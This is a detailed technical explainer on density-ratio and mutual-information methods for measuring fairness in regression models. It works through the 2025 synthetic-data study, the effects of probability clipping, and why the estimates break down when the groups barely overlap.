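Since r = p₁/p₀, r p₀ in the middle term equals p₁. The remaining expression is half the average of g² over the unprivileged group minus the average of g over the privileged group, and the sample provides both averages. The method finds the g that minimizes this difference plus a penalty that discourages overfitting.

In practice, g is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps. Kanamori and colleagues centre up to 100 of them on randomly chosen points from the numerator group, here the privileged one, because the ratio tends to be large there. Their first method, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), requires all weights to be zero or positive, so a computer has to search for the solution. The second, unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF), drops that requirement, solves a set of linear equations and then sets any negative weights to zero. uLSIF is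 faster and numerically more stable.

uLSIF with a single bump is simple to calculate for the same five customers. If the bump is centred on the man at $14,000 and has a width σ of $3,000, its average height over the two men is 0.71, and its average squared height over the three women is 0.13. The bump's weight is 0.71 / (0.13 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the weight is 5.5 and the average estimated ratio over the five customers is 2.39. With λ = 0.1, the weight is 3.1 and the average is 1.34. How fairly the customers appear to be treated therefore depends heavily on λ, which users normally choose by cross-validation together with the width.

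Kanamori and colleagues tested uLSIF on pairs of normal distributions whose means were one unit apart, in 1 to 20 dimensions. The one-dimensional case matches the 2025 study's synthetic design at a mean shift of 1, except that it has 1,000 points in the numerator group and 100 in the other. Over 100 repetitions, uLSIF was about as accurate as logistic regression with Gaussian kernels and five to ten times faster, including the time for cross-validation. But the researchers rescaled the estimated and true ratios separately to add up to 1 before comparing them. An estimator that doubled every ratio, and therefore the mean ratio, would still have got a perfect score.

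Ratio matching needs an extra step for separation and sufficiency. For separation, it divides the two groups' estimated density ratio for y and ŷ together by their estimated density ratio for y alone. If the estimate for y alone is zero or close to zero, the result is undefined or extremely large. This may be why Almajed and colleagues report no valid separation correlations for these methods on the Communities and Crime data.

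### What the α settings measure

The 2025 study lists LSIF and four versions of uLSIF, with α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but does not define α, and Kanamori and colleagues' uLSIF has no such setting. The α is almost certainly the parameter of RuLSIF, or relative uLSIF, in the software that the study cites, Makiyama, Daigavane and Mierzejewski's *A Python Package for Density Ratio Estimation*. The package's current documentation lists RuLSIF separately from uLSIF, which estimates the ordinary density ratio. In the older version 0.2.2, RuLSIF was the only method, according to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In both versions, α applies only to the relative density ratio. The package had no separate option for LSIF, so the method that the study calls LSIF may be RuLSIF with α = 0, which is the same as uLSIF, or may come from other code.

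Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, introduced the relative density ratio:

r_α(x) = p₁(x) / (α p₁(x) + (1 − α) p₀(x))

At α = 0, the relative ratio equals the ordinary ratio. For larger α, the privileged density also appears in the denominator, so the relative ratio can't exceed 1/α however large the ordinary ratio becomes. At α = 1, the numerator and denominator are identical, so the relative ratio is always 1. The table shows the exact values for two normal curves whose means differ by 2.

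| Point | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| x = 4 | 403 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1 |

A smoother target is easier to estimate. In illustrations with 300 points per group, Yamada and colleagues found that the estimates tended to improve as α rose from 0 to 0.5 and 0.95. But each value of α defines a different quantity to estimate, so these results don't compare estimates of the same quantity.

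Averaging makes the problem worse. Almajed and colleagues describe the fairness score as the average ratio over all data points. If they averaged the relative ratios in the same way, and π is the privileged share of the data, the exact score is

1 + (π − α)(1 − α)D, where D = ∫ (p₁ − p₀)² / (α p₁ + (1 − α) p₀) dx

D is zero when the two curves are identical and positive otherwise, so the sign of π − α determines whether unfairness raises or lowers the score. With groups of equal size, moving the curves apart raises the exact score from 1 towards 2 at α = 0.25 and lowers it from 1 towards 0.67 at α = 0.75. At α = 0.5 the score is always 1, because the denominator of the relative ratio is the density of the whole dataset, which cancels in the average. The score is also always 1 at α = 1, so any differences between models' scores there come from estimation error.

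Perfect estimators with α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 would rank the 40 synthetic datasets in opposite orders. The 2025 study ran ratio matching only on the real datasets, where the groups need not be equal, but the same formula applies. Low or negative correlations between these settings are therefore weak evidence that the estimates are bad. Yamada and colleagues avoid the reversal by averaging the relative ratio over the numerator group alone. Halving that average and subtracting one half gives the relative Pearson divergence, a proper measure of difference that, for any α below 1, is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

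### The mutual-information version

Steinberg and colleagues saw two weaknesses in averaged ratios besides the lack of a maximum score. A single point with a tiny probability in the denominator can dominate the score, and an attribute with K categories requires K(K − 1)/2 separate comparisons, or ten for five ethnic groups. Their second estimator uses the same core classifiers to estimate normalised mutual information.

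For each customer, take the probability that the core classifier gives to the customer's actual group, and compute minus its base-2 logarithm. The average over all customers is the log loss L, in bits. It is 0 if the classifier is always certain and right. Let H be the entropy of the group labels, which is the log loss of someone who knows only the group shares. The estimates are then

- independence: 1 − L(ŷ) / H
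- separation: 1 − L(y, ŷ) / L(y)
- sufficiency: 1 − L(y, ŷ) / L(ŷ)

These formulas appear in the paper as mutual information divided by entropy, which is algebraically the same. Each gives the share of the remaining uncertainty about the group that the extra information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

For the five customers, H is 0.97 bits and L(ŷ) is 0.62, so the independence score is 0.36. The separation score is 0.42 and the sufficiency score is 0.19. The sufficiency result differs from that of the ratio version, which averaged 1.03 and looked almost perfectly fair. The true cost changes the classifier's probabilities for two customers, whose sufficiency ratios of 1.50 and 0.67 nearly cancel in an average. The changes don't cancel in the log loss because both make the classifier more accurate.

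The logarithm also limits the effect of confident guesses when they are correct. If ρ(ŷ) for the man at $14,000 rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the mean ratio goes from 1.81 to 30.3, but the information score only rises from 0.36 to 0.42. A confident mistake changes the information score much more. If the classifier instead gives the woman at $11,000 a 0.99 probability of being a man, the information score drops to −0.80. The mean ratio rises to 31.2, almost the same as in the first case, because the averaging step does not use the customer's actual sex.

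The exact value lies between 0 and 1. An estimate also can't exceed 1, because log loss can't be negative, but it falls below 0 whenever the core classifier does worse on new data than the simpler guess it is compared with. A clearly negative estimate is a warning that the classifier is unreliable.

The information version extends easily to more than two groups, because a classifier can output a probability for each. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) extends this version's separation measure to continuous attributes such as age by replacing the classifier with a model that predicts a distribution over ages.

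### The 2020 simulation

Steinberg and colleagues compared the two versions on simulated data. They drew 1,000 true outcomes evenly between −10 and 10, assigned each point to a group at random, and created mock predictions by adding normally distributed noise to the outcomes. In the fair scenario, one of four, the noise was the same for both groups. In "score mean", they shifted one group's predictions, and in "target mean" they shifted the true outcomes instead. In "score variance", the noise had a different spread in each group. They computed every score by ten-fold cross-validation, so they always applied the core classifiers to points outside the training data.

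The first table gives the core classifiers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share they guessed correctly in each of the two groups. A value of 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Scenario | From prediction | From true outcome | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score mean | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Target mean | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Score variance | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

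The paper prints the first two columns in the opposite order, evidently by mistake. According to its text, the prediction reveals nothing about the group in the target-mean scenario, and the independence scores for that scenario are consistent with this, but the printed accuracy for the prediction is 0.69.

| Scenario | Ratio, independence | Ratio, separation | Ratio, sufficiency | Information, independence | Information, separation | Information, sufficiency |
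|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.033 | 1.021 | 1.019 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Score mean | 4.489 | 9.706 | 6.912 | 0.271 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| Target mean | 1.007 | 6.357 | 10.03 | −0.015 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Score variance | 1.167 | 1.733 | 1.494 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.258 |

Both versions rank the criteria in the same order in all three unfair scenarios. In the score-mean scenario, for example, separation is much worse than independence on both measures. The prediction alone is a poor guide to the group because outcomes vary so widely, but someone who also knows the outcome can see the shift and guesses the group correctly 99 per cent of the time. The flexible core detects a difference in spread, as the score-variance row shows.

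The scenarios test whether the scores move in the right direction, but only the fair scenario has true values that are obvious without calculation: 1 for the ratios and 0 for the information scores. The estimates for that scenario are close to these values. Steinberg and colleagues attribute the small negative scores to the use of held-out data, and these disappear when the classifiers score the data they were trained on. They concluded that the information scores were numerically more robust and easier to interpret than the ratios.

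A further difference appeared when they trained a linear model on the Communities and Crime data with an increasing penalty for unfairness. The separation ratio reached its fair value at a weaker penalty than the information score did. They attribute this to averaging, which can make a model that is equally unfair to both groups look fair overall. Exact ratios would not behave this way with unlimited data, because the earlier proof that the mean ratio exceeds 1 unless the two curves are identical also applies within each true outcome. The average separation ratio is therefore 1 only for a model that satisfies separation. If an unfair model looks fair, the error must come from the estimates, either because the core classifier misses part of the difference or because the sample has too few of the points with very large ratios.

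In their follow-up paper, Steinberg and colleagues checked the information version against known values. They built 100 scenarios in which the outcome and prediction had a joint normal distribution within each group, with means and covariances that varied between scenarios. They computed the true mutual information by Monte Carlo integration, which averages over a very large number of random draws. Their fast estimator, which fits the core classifier by least squares, came reasonably close to the true values. Two slower methods, flexible logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour estimator, were more accurate. This comparison did not include the ratio version, which is the only version the 2025 study scored against its known values.

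## What did the test on 40 synthetic datasets find?

Four of the five core classifiers ranked the synthetic datasets close to their true order, and the fifth failed when the groups barely overlapped. Almajed and colleagues designed the test to explain an earlier result on real data, where changing the core classifier could reverse the ranking of the audited models.

### The disagreement on real data

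The researchers reused the 22 models and three datasets from their 2024 comparison. They scored every model with each of the five core classifiers and computed the Spearman correlation between the scores from each pair of cores. The table gives the main results for independence.

| Pair of core classifiers | Law School | Communities and Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
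| Logistic and lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Logistic and Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | -0.49 |
| Logistic and polynomial kernel | 0.15 | -0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian and polynomial kernel | 0.10 | -0.58 | -0.67 |

With 22 models, chance rarely produces a correlation beyond about 0.42 in either direction, so three of the negative values are probably real reversals. On the Insurance data, models that look fair with a Gaussian kernel tend to look unfair with a polynomial one.

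The three linear cores also agreed on separation and sufficiency, with correlations of 0.87 or more. The kernel cores again disagreed. For sufficiency, the polynomial core correlated negatively with the linear cores (-0.19 to -0.37) and with the Gaussian core (-0.42 to -0.70).

Some of this may be due to how the researchers fitted the polynomial core. They report its correlation with logistic regression in two tables, and the figures differ although the data and the models are the same. For separation on the Communities and Crime data, the correlation is -0.07 in one table and 0.69 in the other. Different settings or a different random start could explain the gap, but the researchers don't comment on it. If the polynomial core's ranking changes that much between fits, its disagreement with other cores is weak evidence against density-ratio measures in general.

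Ratio matching did no better. Its correlations with logistic regression ranged from -0.44 to 0.63 for independence and from -0.68 to 0.01 for sufficiency. Part of the disagreement between its settings is expected, because each value of α defines a different target.

Ties also distort these figures. For independence on the Communities and Crime data, the settings α = 0.75 and α = 1 both have a Spearman correlation of 0.33 and a Kendall correlation of 0.27 with logistic regression. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. With 22 models, these values arise if 21 have the same score and the other is second from the end of the logistic regression ranking. Identical scores are correct at α = 1, because Yamada and colleagues' relative ratio is then 1 everywhere. At α = 0.75, they suggest that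 the estimator detected almost no differences between the models. The two settings have a correlation of 1.00 with each other, but this depends on a single model.

### A score that fell from 79.78 to 0.94

Almajed and colleagues suspected that the classifier-based scores disagreed because of probabilities close to 1. With groups of equal size, raising a point's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises its ratio from 999 to 9,999, and a few such points can change the whole average.

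The researchers give the example of one of the 22 models, a ridge regression that predicts crime rates. Its independence score was 79.78 with a logistic core, which gave 112 data points a probability above 0.999. They then clipped the probabilities, replacing any value above a chosen cap with the cap itself. The score fell to 46.17 with a cap of 0.999, 8.19 with a cap of 0.99 and 0.94 with a cap of 0.9. The cap of 0.999 affects only the 112 points, so at least 42 per cent of the original score came from them.

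The model's predictions were the same throughout, but whether it passes an audit could depend on the cap. *Fairness check regression*, the fairmodels manual page for an R function that computes the same kind of score, gives 0.8 as the default boundary for an acceptable value. If the upper limit is the reciprocal, 1.25, this model would pass with a cap of 0.9 but fail with caps of 0.99 and 0.999 and with no cap. The manual page describes the method as experimental and warns that the logistic regression may not converge properly, which can be a sign that group membership is easy to predict.

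A score of 0.94 can't be the model's true value, because the exact mean ratio is never below 1. Caps that low are especially misleading when the groups are unequal. In a dataset where 90 per cent of people are privileged, a probability of 0.9 is the average and corresponds to a density ratio of 1. A cap of 0.9 would prevent any model from scoring above 1, however unfair it was.

### Agreement with the true values

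If extreme probabilities cause the disagreement, the disagreement should grow as the two groups move apart and a point's group becomes easier to predict. Almajed and colleagues tested this on their 40 synthetic datasets, in which the mean shift m rises from 0 to 3.9. They scored each dataset with all five core classifiers and divided the datasets into four bands by mean shift. Within each band, they computed the Spearman correlation between each core's scores and the true independence values. The last two columns below are averages of the reported figures.

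| Mean shift | Logistic | Ridge | Lasso | Gaussian kernel | Polynomial kernel | Average of five | Average without polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1–1.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2–2.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3–3.9 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 | -0.21 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The paper emphasises the fall in the average from 0.94 to 0.66. Most of that fall comes from the polynomial kernel. Without it, the average drops only to 0.88. The Gaussian kernel did slightly better in the last band than in the first. Agreement also didn't fall steadily, as all but the polynomial kernel were most accurate between 1 and 1.9. In the first band the true values range only from 1 to 1.62, so sampling noise can easily change their order.

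The paper's appendix gives Kendall correlations for the same comparison, which can be converted into counts of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Ten datasets form 45 pairs. In the last band, logistic regression misordered 3 of the 45 pairs, lasso 4, the Gaussian kernel 7, ridge 8 and the polynomial kernel 26. Random guessing would misorder about 22. Between 1 and 1.9, the linear cores misordered none and the polynomial kernel misordered 6.

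Each band has few datasets, and each dataset is a single random draw, so small differences in the table mean little. Moving one dataset from last place to first in an otherwise perfect ranking of ten would lower the Spearman correlation from 1.00 to 0.45. The difference between logistic regression and lasso in the last band could easily be chance. The polynomial kernel's decline is harder to attribute to chance, because its correlation falls with each band and ends below zero.

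Histograms of the predicted probabilities partly support the researchers' explanation. For both lasso and the polynomial kernel, the probabilities cluster around 0.5 when m = 0 and near 0 and 1 when m = 3.9. But an accurate classifier would produce the same pattern. At m = 3.9, about 57 per cent of privileged points have a true probability above 0.999. Extreme probabilities are therefore not necessarily errors, and lasso ranked the datasets well despite producing many of them.

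### Agreement between the cores

Almajed and colleagues also compared the cores with one another, as an auditor without true values would have to do. They included separation in this comparison, using the second feature, which is pure noise, as the true outcome. The table shows the correlations for six of the ten pairs, with independence before the slash and separation after it.

| Pair of core classifiers | m = 0–0.9 | m = 1–1.9 | m = 2–2.9 | m = 3–3.9 |
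|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and ridge | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Logistic and lasso | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Logistic and Gaussian kernel | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Logistic and polynomial kernel | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.48 | -0.12 / 0.09 |
| Ridge and Gaussian kernel | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.49 |
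| Gaussian and polynomial kernel | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.54 | -0.35 / -0.35 |

For independence, the average over all ten pairs falls from 0.90 in the first band to 0.46 in the last. The average over the six pairs that don't involve the polynomial kernel falls from 0.92 to 0.83. For separation, the average falls from 0.91 to 0.52 over all pairs and from 0.92 to 0.80 over the pairs without the polynomial kernel.

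In the last band, the linear cores' correlations with one another are the same for separation and independence. This is expected if they give almost no weight to the second feature, because the exact separation and independence values are equal in these data. The kernel cores' correlations differ more between separation and independence, which suggests that the irrelevant second feature affects their estimates.

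On the most widely separated synthetic groups, ridge's correlation with the true values was 0.78, against 0.96 for logistic regression, probably because ridge's penalty shrinks the slope. The gap is surprising because the two methods' rankings matched perfectly on the real data.

### Clipping the probabilities at 0.99

The researchers next clipped every core's probabilities at 0.99, which they call thresholding, and recomputed the correlations between cores in the last band.

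| Pair of core classifiers | Independence, before | Independence, after | Separation, before | Separation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and ridge | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Logistic and Gaussian kernel | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Logistic and polynomial kernel | -0.12 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Ridge and Gaussian kernel | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Ridge and polynomial kernel | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
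| Lasso and Gaussian kernel | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Lasso and polynomial kernel | -0.05 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian and polynomial kernel | -0.35 | 0.95 | -0.35 | 0.47 |

Agreement improved for every pair, and most for pairs that included the polynomial kernel. (The paper's text attributes the improvements for independence from 0.54 to 0.90 and from 0.21 to 0.98 to lasso, but its table lists them under ridge.) The large gains show that the polynomial kernel's erratic rankings came mainly from its highest probabilities. Once those were capped, it ranked the datasets almost exactly as logistic regression did.

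Clipping also changes what the score measures. The next table shows the exact mean ratio for two equal groups and the average score a perfectly accurate classifier would give with each cap.

| Mean shift | Privileged points with a true probability above 0.99 | No cap (true value) | Cap of 0.999 | Cap of 0.99 | Cap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 10% | 27.8 | 22.5 | 11.9 | 3.2 |
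| 3 | 49% | 4,052 | 163 | 30.5 | 4.0 |
| 3.9 | 78% | 2.02 million | 331 | 41.8 | 4.3 |

At m = 3.9, the true value is about 2 million, but a cap of 0.99 reduces it to about 42. Between m = 3 and m = 3.9, the true value becomes 500 times larger, while the clipped value rises by little more than a third. As the groups move further apart, the clipped value approaches a limit of 49.5, half of the highest odds the cap allows.

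This also explains why the cores agree after clipping. With a cap of 0.99, every point above the cap contributes a ratio of 99, whether a core gave it a probability of 0.991 or 0.99999. At m = 3.9, these points make up more than 90% of the exact clipped score. The score therefore depends mostly on how many points are above the cap, and classifiers can agree on that number even if their unclipped ratios for individual points differ by a factor of a thousand.

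A clipped score can still rank datasets correctly because its exact value rises with the mean shift, so the clipped rankings in the last band may well be close to the true order. But Almajed and colleagues report only how well the clipped scores agree with one another. They had the true values for independence and could have checked whether the scores agreed on the right ranking by repeating their earlier comparison using the clipped scores. Even a perfect ranking would not help a regulator who has to compare a score with a fixed limit.

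The same trade-off occurs in importance sampling, which uses density ratios as weights to estimate averages under one distribution from a sample of another. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) finds that truncating large ratios can greatly improve stability but biases the largest weights downward. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) adds that clipping the weights breaks the exact identity behind the technique. The cap breaks a similar identity in the synthetic data. The exact ratios average 1 over the unprivileged group at every mean shift, but with a cap of 0.99 they average 0.63 at m = 3 and 0.31 at m = 3.9.

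*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) proves, under mild conditions, that the bias of a truncated estimate disappears as the sample grows if the cap on the ratio also grows without bound, but more slowly than the sample size. A fixed probability cap of 0.99 does not meet this condition, so at m = 3.9, more data would only bring the clipped score closer to 42.

### Clipping on real data

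The same cap had mixed effects on the three real datasets. For independence, the correlation between the Gaussian and polynomial kernels fell from 0.10 to -0.21 on Law School and stayed at -0.58 on Communities and Crime and -0.67 on Insurance. The paper also reports an improvement from 0.53 to 0.64 between lasso and the Gaussian kernel on Communities and Crime, and no change on the other two datasets. But its main table has no correlation of 0.53 for that pair under any of the three criteria, so it is unclear what improved.

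If a cap of 0.99 leaves the correlation between two cores unchanged, it probably left their rankings unchanged too, most likely because few or none of their probabilities were above 0.99. Extreme probabilities would then not explain why the two kernels ranked the Insurance models in nearly opposite orders. The researchers similarly conclude from the mixed results that factors beyond high probabilities may contribute.

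### What the researchers concluded

Almajed and colleagues conclude that the choice of density-ratio estimator can change which models appear fairer, and that the overlap between the groups could affect how consistent the estimates are. In the abstract, they describe "major issues" with the whole approach and call for more reliable methods. Almajed's 2025 dissertation, *Evaluation of Machine Learning Fairness in Regression Domain*, uses synthetic datasets in the same way in its fourth study. There, Almajed is more cautious about the cause, concluding that the data distribution may be responsible "in certain cases".

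The synthetic test shows that low overlap can make a polynomial core fail and can weaken ridge, but it doesn't show that low overlap caused the disagreement on real data. By the earlier rough conversion, the gaps between groups on Communities and Crime correspond to mean shifts of about 1.2 to 1.5. The correlation between logistic regression and the Gaussian kernel was 0.96 on synthetic data in that range, but 0.11 on the real Communities and Crime data. The synthetic datasets in that range are easier to rank because their true values run from 1.86 to 19, which may explain part of the difference.

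The researchers also left ratio matching out of the synthetic test, so the test can't explain why those methods disagreed on the real datasets. It also doesn't show that classifier-based scores are poor in general, because plain logistic regression had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true values in every band. However, its straight-line formula is exactly right for two normal curves of equal spread, an advantage it may not have on real predictions.

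## Why do estimates fail when the groups barely overlap?

At large mean shifts, estimates of the mean ratio fail because the sample has too few of the points that determine the average, and because the core classifier makes large errors in the ratios of the points that are there. A better classifier would reduce these errors, but it could not make up for the missing points.

### Missing points

Suppose an auditor knew the exact density ratio, r(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and only had to average it over the sample. The population average over the unprivileged group is 1 at every mean shift, so differences between datasets come from the privileged group. A value x contributes to the privileged average in proportion to its ratio times the height of the privileged curve. Multiplying the two formulas gives

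r(x) p₁(x) = exp(m²) × φ(x − 2m)

where φ is the standard normal curve. The privileged points are centred on m, but their contributions to the average are centred on 2m, another m standard deviations out. Half of the population average comes from points above 2m. At m = 2, about 11 of 500 privileged points lie there. At m = 3.9 the expected number is 0.02, so nearly every sample has none. For the insurer, half of the privileged average at that shift comes from men with predictions above $25,600. Only about one man in 21,000 has a prediction that high.

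The variance shows how many points would be enough. For a privileged point m + Z, the ratio is exp(m²/2 + mZ) and its square is exp(m² + 2mZ). The average of exp(2mZ) is exp(2m²), so the squared ratio averages exp(3m²). Subtracting the square of the mean, exp(2m²), gives the variance, and dividing by exp(2m²) gives the relative variance:

[exp(3m²) − exp(2m²)] / exp(2m²) = exp(m²) − 1

With n privileged points, the standard error of the average, as a share of its true value, is the square root of (exp(m²) − 1)/n. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 100 × (exp(m²) − 1) privileged points.

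| Mean shift | Privileged points above 2m, expected out of 500 | Relative standard error with 500 points | Points needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 6% | 170 |
| 2 | 11 | 33% | 5,400 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 400% | 810,000 |
| 3.9 | 0.02 | 9,000% | 400 million |

At m = 3.9, even a standard error as large as the true value would take 4 million privileged points.

Most samples give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is enormously too high, so the 9,000 per cent doesn't mean that a typical estimate is 90 times too high. With 500 privileged points at m = 3.9, the typical average is a little more than a quarter of the population value, and the single largest ratio accounts for nearly half of that average.

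The average ratio over the unprivileged group has the same relative error, because in both groups the ratio is a constant times exp(mZ). The population value of this average is known to be 1, so an auditor can use it as a partial check on real data. If the estimated ratios average 0.3 over the unprivileged group, either the ratios are wrong or the sample is too small, and the score is unreliable in both cases.

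### Small errors in the slope

In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the ratio. For a mean shift of 3.9, the exact log ratio is the straight line 3.9x − 7.6. Suppose a classifier's fitted line has the right intercept but a slope that is 10 per cent too steep. At x = 7, which is about where the largest of 500 privileged values falls, the log ratio is too high by 0.39 × 7 = 2.73, so the ratio is 15 times too high. If the fitted line has the same slope error but is instead correct where the curves cross, at x = 1.95, the ratio at x = 7 is still 7 times too high.

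An error of 10 per cent is common. The figures below are for 500 points in each group and come from the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of a logistic regression. The last column shows the population average of the fitted ratios over the privileged group when the slope is one standard error too steep and the line pivots around the crossing point.

| Mean shift | Standard error of the slope | As a share of the slope | Average fitted ratio, relative to the true average |
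|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 8% | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6% | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 0.22 | 7% | 2.7 times |
| 3.9 | 0.40 | 10% | 11 times |

The slope estimate is almost as accurate at m = 3.9 as at m = 1, but the score estimate is much less accurate because the score depends on the exponential of the slope.

Training does little to correct such errors, because the classifier already labels those points correctly. If it gives a privileged point log odds of 12, the log loss for that point is about 0.000006. At log odds of 20, the loss is 0.000000002. The difference is far too small to affect the fit, even though the second ratio is 3,000 times the first. The classifier estimates the slope almost entirely from the region where both groups occur, which runs from about x = 0.9 to x = 3.0 in a typical sample at m = 3.9, and has to extrapolate from there to x = 7.

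Logistic regression extrapolates with a straight line, which is correct for this data. A polynomial has extra terms that the overlapping region barely constrains. This is consistent with the 2025 study, where the polynomial core failed on the most separated groups. All five cores scored the same points, so a shortage of points can't explain why only one of them failed.

A method that assumes no particular shape for the ratio has no basis for extrapolating. In *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, Holzmann and Meister (2026) fit a polynomial to the ratio only in a small neighbourhood of each point. They prove that the estimator's error shrinks as fast as any method's can for ratios of a given smoothness. The proof requires a minimum denominator density near the point, but at x = 7 the unprivileged density is only about one hundred-billionth.

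### Complete separation

Logistic regression can also fail completely. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) illustrates this with two normal curves of standard deviation 1, centred on m and −m, so its m is half the mean shift used here. If every point sampled from one curve is positive and every point from the other is negative, a steeper slope always fits the labels better. The fitted slope then grows without limit, although the true slope is only 2m. This can happen even though the straight-line formula is correct and would recover the exact ratio from unlimited data.

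The chance that n points drawn from the upper curve are all positive is at least 1 − n exp(−m²/2). The sample size needed to avoid the breakdown therefore grows exponentially with m².

The breakdown does not happen in the 40 synthetic datasets. At a mean shift of 3.9, Choi and colleagues' m is 1.95, and with 500 points their bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The exact calculation, however, shows that about 13 of the 500 points in each group fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, and that the chance of any cut-off completely separating the two samples is less than one in a billion. At this sample size, complete separation becomes likely only at a mean shift of about 6.

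Estimates can be poor well before that. In a two-dimensional example with means at (0, 0) and (3, 3), which are 4.2 standard deviations apart, Choi and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's log ratios were noticeably inaccurate.

### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the general problem the density chasm: when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can guess the group almost perfectly with a poor estimate of the ratio. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence (the average log ratio) exceeded about 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

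Rhodes and colleagues built an example to show that a limited sample alone can spoil a classifier, without other faults such as the wrong formula or incomplete training. They used two normal distributions with the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one-millionth. The classifier had the correct formula and one unknown parameter, which they found by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the correct value, and exponential increases in the sample size reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence in this example is about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rule of thumb and not a safe limit.

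In the synthetic data, the KL divergence, m²/2, reaches only 7.6 nats, at m = 3.9. It would reach 20 nats at m = 6.3, close to the shift at which samples of 500 separate completely. The synthetic datasets therefore stop well short of the chasm that Rhodes and colleagues describe. The mean ratio becomes inaccurate at smaller shifts because it averages the ratios rather than their logarithms. If the line pivots around the crossing point, a slope 10 per cent too steep makes the estimated KL divergence 10 per cent too high, but makes the privileged average about 11 times its true value.

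### Bach's analysis of the same model

Bach studied two normal distributions that differ only in their means, with any number of features d. He compared two ways of estimating the log ratio, neither of which is logistic regression.

The KL fit assumes that the log ratio is a straight line. It chooses the slope that makes the average log ratio over the privileged group as large as possible, after subtracting the logarithm of the average ratio over the unprivileged group. With n₁ privileged and n₀ unprivileged observations, many features and many more observations than features, the expected error without a penalty is approximately

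d/(2n₁) + exp(m²) × d/(2n₀)

Here the error is half the squared distance between the fitted slopes and the true ones. The factor exp(m²) also appears in the variance of the mean ratio, for the same reason. The fit averages exponentials over the unprivileged group, so a few points in that group's far tail control the result. For both samples to contribute the same error, the unprivileged one has to be 2.7 times as large as the privileged one at m = 1, and 55 times as large at m = 2.

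This exponential growth applies to the KL fit, not to logistic regression, where no single point affects the slope as much. For one feature and 500 points per group, the calculation behind Bach's formula gives the KL fit's slope a standard error of 0.74 at m = 2. The corresponding standard error for logistic regression is 0.12.

The KL fit also fails sooner than logistic regression. Banzato, Drton and colleagues (2025), in *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators*, prove exactly when it has a solution. With one feature, the numerator group's average must lie strictly inside the range of the denominator group's values. In their example, the denominator values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a numerator average of 1 gives a solution. If the average is 2, the fit approaches its best value as the slope increases but never reaches it, and if the average is 3, the fit improves without limit. Bach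 derives the same condition for his model. In the synthetic data, the privileged average lies outside the unprivileged range in about half of samples at m = 3 and in about 98 per cent at m = 3.9. Logistic regression requires only that the two groups' ranges overlap, so it still has a solution in practically all of those samples.

A ridge penalty on the slope guarantees a solution but biases it. With penalty strength τ and unlimited data, the fitted slope is m/(1 + τ) instead of m.

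The alternative, a spectral method, avoids exponentials. It rewrites the KL divergence as a continuous blend of simpler divergences, each with a mixture of the two groups in the denominator. Yamada and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to keep their relative density ratio bounded. The spectral method estimates each piece by least squares from the means and covariances of the two samples, then combines the pieces into a log ratio. It fits straight lines to curved quantities, so it is biased even with unlimited data and no penalty, but its results vary less between samples.

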